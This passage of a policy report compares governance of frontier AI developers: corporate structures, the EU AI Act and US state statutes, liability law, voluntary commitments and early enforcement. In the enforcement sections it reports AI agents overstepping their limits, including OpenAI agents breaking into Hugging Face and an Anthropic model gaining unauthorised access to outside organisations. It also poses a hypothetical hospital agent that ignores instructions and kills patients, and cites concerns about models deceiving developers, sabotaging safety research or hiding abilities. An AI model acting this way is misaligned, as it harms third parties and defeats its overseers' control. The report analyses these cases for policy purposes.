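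The memorandum also gives California unusual access to a private company. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, the loss of its power to appoint directors, or a headquarters outside California. This notice gives the state time to go to court in San Francisco, where the two sides have agreed to settle disputes, but no power to veto the change. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

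The weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI must train these directors in their separate duties every year, but one of the trainers is the company's compliance chief. Delaware required that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and CAISI, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

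### xAI and Google DeepMind

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status without announcing the change, which journalists found in state records more than a year later. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its mission. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, so xAI's directors now answer to a parent company that Musk controls.

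Google DeepMind has never had a protected mission. It is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's prospectus for its 2004 public share sale featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but ABC News points out that the motto had no legal force.

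| Firm | Who can remove directors | Who can enforce the mission | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before the offering | The trust for four seats, shareholders for three | Holders of 2 percent of the shares | The certificate, but not the trust agreement |
| Anthropic since the offering | The trust for a majority, in practice the founders for the rest | Holders of $2 million of shares, and the trust by replacing directors | Securities filings on votes, trustees and risks |
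| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation, and both attorneys general | The California agreement and a yearly report |
| xAI | Its parent company, under Musk | Nobody, since it has no protected mission | What its parent discloses |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin, for Alphabet's board | Nobody, for the same reason | Alphabet's filings, which cover the whole group |

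### Do these structures restrain the firms?

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that its structure makes directors accountable and gives them the right incentives when a decision could have consequences far beyond the firm. Trustees without shares have no financial reason to favour a profitable release, and directors know that the trust can replace them. The structure is also hard to abandon, because Delaware's general rules require both board approval and a shareholder vote to amend a company's certificate of incorporation. Musk could easily end xAI's benefit status, but Anthropic's founders would first have to persuade a board whose majority the trust chooses, or find a way to overrule the trust.

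Critics can point to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which used its full legal authority in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most employees threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, so it is still unknown how such a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model.

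The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the campaigner Robert Weissman, who calls the foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks the attempt by OpenAI's board to do so in 2023, but employees and a popular chief executive defeated the board, which helps his case. That defeat is also a warning for Anthropic, where founders and employees can overrule the trust by formal vote, if Mowshowitz is right.

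Defenders could reply that Anthropic has removed the other source of pressure, because outside investors now have few useful votes. This is a gain if the founders are more cautious than the market. But it does not restrain founders who are less cautious, and they no longer have to fear that shareholders alarmed by a scandal will vote them out.

Past experience does little to settle the argument. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described Anthropic as about to become the most valuable public benefit corporation. Earlier listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, and none makes anything comparably dangerous. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

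In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its mission. Investors valued the company at $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, so they apparently don't expect the mission to cost them much. They could be wrong, or they might believe a reputation for safety brings in customers.

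OpenAI's conditions are the best counterexample to the claim that everything depends on the firm's own goodwill. Elected officials negotiated them, and at least one of those officials can sue the company if it breaks them. In Shavell's model, a firm that counts only its own losses spends too little on preventing harm to others. The conditions could matter because a director who must ignore shareholders' returns when deciding safety questions is supposed to count others' losses in full.

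Enforcing that duty requires technical capacity that neither attorney general is known to have. OpenAI must pay for experts whom California hires to review a change of control or mission, but the memorandum provides no such funding for judging a safety test. Aprill notes that outsiders struggle to tell how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little. If the safety committee wrongly approved a release, California's lawyers could ask about it at the quarterly meetings, but they would need enough technical knowledge to ask the right questions.

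## What AI statutes and liability law require of firms

Company law leaves directors largely free to decide how careful their firm should be. Legislators have begun to limit that freedom with statutes written for AI developers, and people harmed by a model can also sue under older liability law. In the United States, the new statutes mainly require developers to disclose how they handle danger, while the duty to be careful still comes from older law. The EU AI Act imposes both a duty to disclose and a duty to be careful.

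### Four statutes compared

Two of the four main statutes already apply. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor do not start until 2028.

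The state laws are very similar because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's bill had different definitions, duties and penalties until the governor demanded an amendment that aligned it with California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in the same way. The definition covers a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

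| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California |
| What firms must publish | A summary of training data | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | As California | As California |
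| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Outside check | The Commission can evaluate a model, and the code normally calls for outside testers | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general, with the emergency management agency |
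| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |
| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law | Special protection for safety staff | General state labour law only | Special protection for safety staff |

According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, the American states' computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. In the states, a start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue need only publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, and the main penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* predicts that more efficient training will produce models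 that fall below the states' threshold but outperform today's frontier models. It recommends that California attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model.

The penalties differ far more than the definitions. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that just passes the $500 million revenue test. Lawfare calculates that the EU's maximum penalty would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. By Becker's formula, a single $1 million penalty would barely deter a firm of that size. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the firm would need to commit thousands of violations to approach the EU maximum.

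The Commission also has powers over the model itself. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the documents are insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, bring in outside experts and ask for access to source code. It can require a developer under Article 93 to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept a developer's offer to fix the problem and make that offer legally binding. None of the state frontier laws gives officials the power to test a model or take it off the market.

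Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same ceiling on fines, 3 percent of turnover, for a developer that withholds documents or access as for other breaches. Lawfare incorrectly reports a lower ceiling for withholding, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. With a lower ceiling, a firm with something serious to hide might prefer to withhold it and pay the smaller fine.

### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

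A firm that takes poor precautions can satisfy a duty to disclose by publishing an accurate account of them, but a duty to be safe requires it to take adequate precautions.

The state laws mostly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages models it uses only in-house. The laws don't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security information if it gives a reason.

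The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, which requires companies to describe an investment honestly but lets them sell a bad one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. On this view, a disclosure law is a partial answer to the evidence dilemma.

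However, the state laws go beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a firm promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release and then skips the test, the attorney general can sue. The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the developer decides how much to promise and can later revise the framework. In New York and Illinois it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so a firm could apparently weaken a commitment and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

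Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* seems to overstate what SB 53 does when it argues that the law's catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the words "due care" appear in the findings, which carry no penalty. Legislators explain there that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

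Earlier bills included safety duties. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's original bill would have barred developers from releasing models they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

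The EU AI Act sets two layers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to these models broadly and mostly concerns information. Developers must keep technical documentation, help companies that build on their models understand them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk, requiring their developers to assess and reduce that risk and keep the models secure.

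The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Those who sign agree to set their own risk criteria in advance and not to release a model that doesn't meet them. Developers therefore have a lot of influence over the standard in Europe too, but the Commission can reject their judgment and order changes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta did not and must show compliance in other ways.

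### Audits and the cost of supervision

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with frontier model safety specialists, and no financial interest in the developer. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

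The auditor examines whether the firm has substantially complied with the law's disclosure and framework duties, and assesses the firm's internal controls. It does not have to decide whether the framework is any good, so a firm with a lax framework could pass easily. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the public and state copies of its report can leave out sensitive material.

California has started to build a similar market, but using it is voluntary. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which creates a certification system for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives state officials until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria and until December 2027 to take the first step for auditors. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s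 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations to make outside verification compulsory, which would need new legislation.

New York and Illinois also charge each large developer a proportional share of the cost of administering their laws. These fees could protect the states' offices from the annual budget fights that affect CAISI. New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, so it may be able to adapt without waiting for legislators.

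### One incident under each law

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue has signed the EU's code and releases a model in January 2027. On Monday 1 March, an agent running on the model is doing computer maintenance for a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Dublin. It ignores its instructions, breaks into another part of the network and shuts down equipment that monitors patients. One patient dies in each city. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March, the developer's staff learn enough to conclude that the model was responsible.

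| Who must hear from the developer | Deadline | What the developer must tell them |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable authority, such as the police, if more people are in imminent danger | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | That the incident has happened |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model |
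| Illinois' emergency management agency and attorney general | Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | The same |
| The EU AI Office | Monday 8 March for a serious cybersecurity breach, Saturday 13 March for a death | The harm, the chain of events and the firm's response, with later updates |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Thursday 18 March | The same as in New York |

The EU deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice, since the Act itself specifies only "without undue delay".

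The developer has to report in the three states because it lost control of a model and somebody died. If a criminal had instead told the agent to attack the hospitals, the developer could reasonably conclude that it owed the states no report. Nobody would have lost control of the agent in the ordinary sense, and two deaths are far below the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would still have to report in the EU, because the Act covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death.

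In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but hurt nobody. The states would require a report of such a break-in only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a developer cannot make that judgment with confidence. It proposes instead that developers report any of a list of observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone was harmed.

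European law is also unclear about such a case. The Act covers "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, so it has accepted the broader reading at least once.

The state rules cover models that a developer uses only in-house more clearly than the EU's rules do. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, and it is uncertain how far they extend to internal models. The state incident rules cover internal models, and large developers must send officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But they only have to summarise the assessments they have done, so a developer that does fewer assessments can report less to the state.

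Officials in all three states must keep the reports they receive out of the public records system. The public will see only combined, anonymous information in yearly reports, which start in Illinois in 2029. The state frontier laws do not require the developer to fix the model, withdraw it or contact the families, but the Commission could order the developer to fix or withdraw the model in Europe.

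### Protection for whistleblowers

A developer's own employees may be the only people who know that it has hidden an incident or ignored its framework. Illinois prohibits developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report to the attorney general, the emergency management agency, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the firm. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the firm has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates and share the disclosures with directors at least every quarter, except any director the employee has accused.

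This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who found the same evidence would have to rely on other laws. Journalists are not among the permitted recipients of disclosures. The main civil penalty does not apply to retaliation, and the act creates no right to sue. An employee who lost their job would probably have to sue under Illinois' general Whistleblower Act, which remains available.

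California's protection is similar, but it lets employees sue under the labour code and recover their legal fees if they win. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial danger to the public. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it can protect people who go public in some emergencies. However, it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most frontier developers' safety staff work elsewhere.

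### What the EU postponed

The EU's 2026 amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until late 2027 and 2028. It did not change the rules for AI models or the Commission's new powers, according to Wilson Sonsini. It also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content if their systems were already on the market.

Developers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

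### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state frontier statutes. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois legislators had gone ahead with AI regulation anyway. Members of Congress have since drafted several federal frameworks, but these remain proposals.

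Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal statute to replace state rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This objection to state rules is fairly weak for the present frontier laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found overwhelming convergence between the first two, California's and New York's, and a firm that reports within 72 hours in New York will easily meet California's deadline. The objection could become stronger if more states follow Illinois in adding their own requirements.

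The states have also prepared for federal rules. New York's office can let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal one. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole act by complying with equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include comparable audits. A federal standard without such audits would therefore not displace the Illinois act unless Congress expressly overrode it. Illinois has also barred its cities from regulating frontier models.

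### China's filing system

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching a public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under an accompanying standard, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of answers must avoid 31 listed risks, many of which concern political content, discrimination or privacy.

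New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement before operating a frontier model there. The statement covers ownership and contact details, and officials have no stated power to reject it on the grounds that the model is dangerous. China's system gives the government much more control over a launch, but it is a poor template for overseeing catastrophic risk. It focuses on the content that public services generate, and it generally exempts models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public.

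### Negligence

None of the three state frontier laws lets a victim sue for a violation, but each leaves other legal duties in place. The family of the patient in Chicago could still sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the death.

Fault is hard to prove because frontier models have no settled standard of care. The state disclosure laws may help, which makes Brookings' argument more convincing for private lawsuits than for SB 53 itself. A lawyer could ask why a developer did less than its published framework promised, or compare that framework with a competitor's. But a court does not have to accept common industry practice as reasonable care, and a developer might promise less if it expects lawyers to cite its promises in court.

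Causation may be even harder to prove. The hospital might have configured the agent badly, or its network might have lacked basic protections. The agent may also behave differently when experts repeat the task. New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer can increase a risk and still avoid liability. Suppose that a skilled attacker had a 60 percent chance of succeeding without an AI model and a 90 percent chance with it. If the attack succeeds, the probability that it needed the model's help is

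(90 − 60) / 90 = 33 percent.

Courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50 percent. The developer raised the chance of a successful attack by half, which implies that it caused about one in three successful attacks, so on these figures alone the victims would lose. Across many such attacks, the developer would pay for none of the harm it caused, and liability would give it too little reason to take care.

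### Product liability

Product liability law can let victims win by showing that a defect in a product injured them, without proving that the firm was careless. U.S. law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product, because courts have often treated it as a service or as information. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, in a suit brought by a mother after her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no final ruling.

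Even where software counts as a product, many states expect a claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. That brings back much of the difficulty of proving fault. The Chicago family would need an expert to identify a safeguard the developer should have used and show that it would have stopped the agent.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more favourable to victims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. The family in Dublin would not have to prove carelessness, assuming that Ireland has put the directive into national law. If they have a plausible case, a judge can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the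 judge can presume whichever the family shows to be likely.

The developer could still rebut these presumptions. In many countries, it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence suits AI developers well, because even they do not fully understand the technology. The directive compensates only individuals, for harms such as death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so the hospital group would have to use another kind of claim for its business losses. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

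### Consumer, securities and hacking law

American consumer-protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as a developer advertising tests it never ran. The penalties may be larger than under the frontier laws. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges can count violations by the number of people affected. If a false safety claim reached one million Californian customers, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. A judge would almost certainly choose a much lower figure.

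Securities law punishes firms that mislead investors. It became more relevant to AI safety when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it lied. But the law compensates investors for their financial losses and does not compensate people injured by a model, and a firm that frankly warns investors about a dangerous product has usually done what the law requires.

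Criminal liability under the US computer hacking statute generally requires intent, which a developer may lack when its agent breaks into a stranger's computer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks prosecutors have a reasonable argument that the statute still applies and should test it, but it also wants Congress to pass a law covering developers who recklessly let their agents do this.

### Does existing law suffice?

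Those who think general law is enough point out that fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are already illegal whatever tools a person uses, and that hospitals, banks and airlines already have regulators who know their industries' dangers. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks where companies apply AI matters as much as managing the frontier models, and that model developers cannot be expected to do it alone. The hospital example supports part of this argument, since better network security might have saved both patients and the hospital knew its own equipment far better than the developer did.

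General law also imposes a duty to take care, which the state AI statutes largely lack. That duty applies to small developers and cheap models, and legislators don't have to guess a computing threshold in advance.

Suing a hacker or a terrorist is rarely useful, since many are abroad or have no money. Lawsuits against developers come after the harm and depend on evidence that the firm holds. If the damage exceeds the firm's assets, the firm cannot pay in full, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Near misses do not lead to lawsuits, although they may be the best warning of a later disaster. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that regulating each use of AI separately can be as onerous as regulating models, and is often much more so. Every sectoral regulator would also need some of the expertise that governments struggle to gather in a single office.

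General law therefore seems to work best for ordinary injuries with an identifiable victim and a solvent defendant, especially under the EU's new product rules. It works much less well for rare catastrophes and for models that never leave the developer's premises. The state statutes fill some of that gap by giving officials information before anyone sues. They would do more if developers had to report a model's dangerous escape before it killed someone.

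## Whether firms have kept their promises and how the law has been enforced

The state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to keep promises they wrote themselves. Firms made many such promises before anyone could enforce them. Researchers have checked how well the firms kept them, mainly by reading what the firms publish.

### Scores for voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's disclosed conduct against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent.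 Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means only that the company published nothing that earned a mark. It may have done nothing, or it may have excellent security that it keeps private to avoid helping thieves. A high score can overstate what a firm does, because the firm may not follow the good procedures it describes. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and in November 2026 California sued it, alleging that it had misled the public about how safely it tests its models.

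The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores firms out of 100 on what they disclose about building a model, what the model can do and how people use it. It doesn't measure whether firms keep their promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 a year earlier. The average was 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall is probably because the index added harder questions and new companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A high score for openness is also different from being safe, since IBM does not train frontier models and so has fewer dangerous secrets to keep.

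The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that wants strict limits on advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade firms on safety, using public documents and the firms' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five firms, including xAI and Meta, got a D or D-. A year earlier, Anthropic had a C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a D+. The institute changed its indicators between editions, so the gap between the top three firms and the rest is more reliable evidence than the top three's improvement over time. No firm got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

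### Anthropic's promise to pause

A firm can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stopping the training of more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its safety pledge was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026) that stopping alone would not help anyone if rivals carried on. If only the careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence over how the technology develops. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic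 to publishing regular reports on risk.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told TIME that the reporting was welcome, but he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that people wanted a promise to pause because they expected competition to tempt firms to continue, so a promise that firms can drop when they face competition fails in the situation it was meant for.

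I find no way to reconcile these positions from the firm's side alone.

Kaplan may be right that a pause by one developer would achieve little, which is a reason for a law that binds every developer at once. Anthropic's decision also shows how a firm could comply fully with a law like SB 53 for years while promising less and less.

### The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

After a meeting with President Trump in late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, outlines its four points:

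- Each firm adopts internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended.
- It gives its oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't.
- It submits to assessment by third parties.
- It has an independent committee of its board review internal progress reports on these controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. As Duball points out, he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which could sue a developer for deceiving the public about its safety practices. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as "a start", but it isn't clear what would follow, because Trump still opposes federal legislation.

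There is some evidence that firms have acted on the third point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, both from autumn 2026, announced continuing access for outside evaluators. Anthropic's announcement came about two weeks after the accord, so the company had probably been planning the change already. OpenAI also had a board-level safety committee before it signed. Nobody seems to have published a check of all six firms against the four points, which would be difficult because the assessment requirements are broad. Wang, Huang and colleagues complained that parts of the 2023 commitments were likewise too vague to score properly.

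The accord may still have some legal effect. If a firm falsely tells the public that independent assessors examine its models, a state attorney general can treat the statement as deceptive. California has used this kind of argument against OpenAI.

### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests covering safety, security and copyright, but dates them 1 September. The earlier date is more likely to be right because Mätzler is a lawyer writing specifically about the requests, though the Office could have sent them in more than one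 batch.

Writing to more than 30 companies is ambitious for an office with only about 70 people who could work on these rules, or roughly two per company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI had advised the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A broad first round gives officials an overview of the whole industry, but staff have to read the answers and notice what is missing.

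In October the Office turned to two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that it had sent them requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, which the Office judged insufficient.

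Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, calls this an investigation, which may be too strong a word, since a request for information does not accuse a company of anything. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Hugging Face agents ran on experimental models inside a company's testing environment. If it doesn't, the Commission has much weaker powers over models that only the developer can see than over models that outsiders can already examine.

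By 24 November the Commission was still questioning the two companies, and civil-society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had apparently imposed no fines or corrective measures by early December.

We can infer little from this about whether developers comply, because four months is too short to finish a contested case under a new law. The main duties of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, began in March 2024, and the Commission issued its first fines under that law, against Apple and Meta, 13 months later.

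The Commission may also hold back for political reasons. Soares reported that when it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Most of the leading AI developers are also American. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months, which end by early February 2027, would probably shape enforcement for years. Touzet's organisation wants tough enforcement, but the prediction is plausible because firms will be deciding now how much effort to put into their answers.

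### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but no penalty under it had become public by early December.

The first public accusation that a firm had broken the law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

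OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought the wording was clear.

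A court could decide what the disputed sentence in the framework meant. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, somebody would then have to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An attorney general without machine-learning engineers would find it hard to choose between these claims.

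A law that punishes firms for breaking their promises may encourage them to write vague ones, which are harder to break. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Agencies often have good reasons for such silence, but it means outsiders can't tell whether officials examined a complaint and rejected it or lacked the skills or time to examine it.

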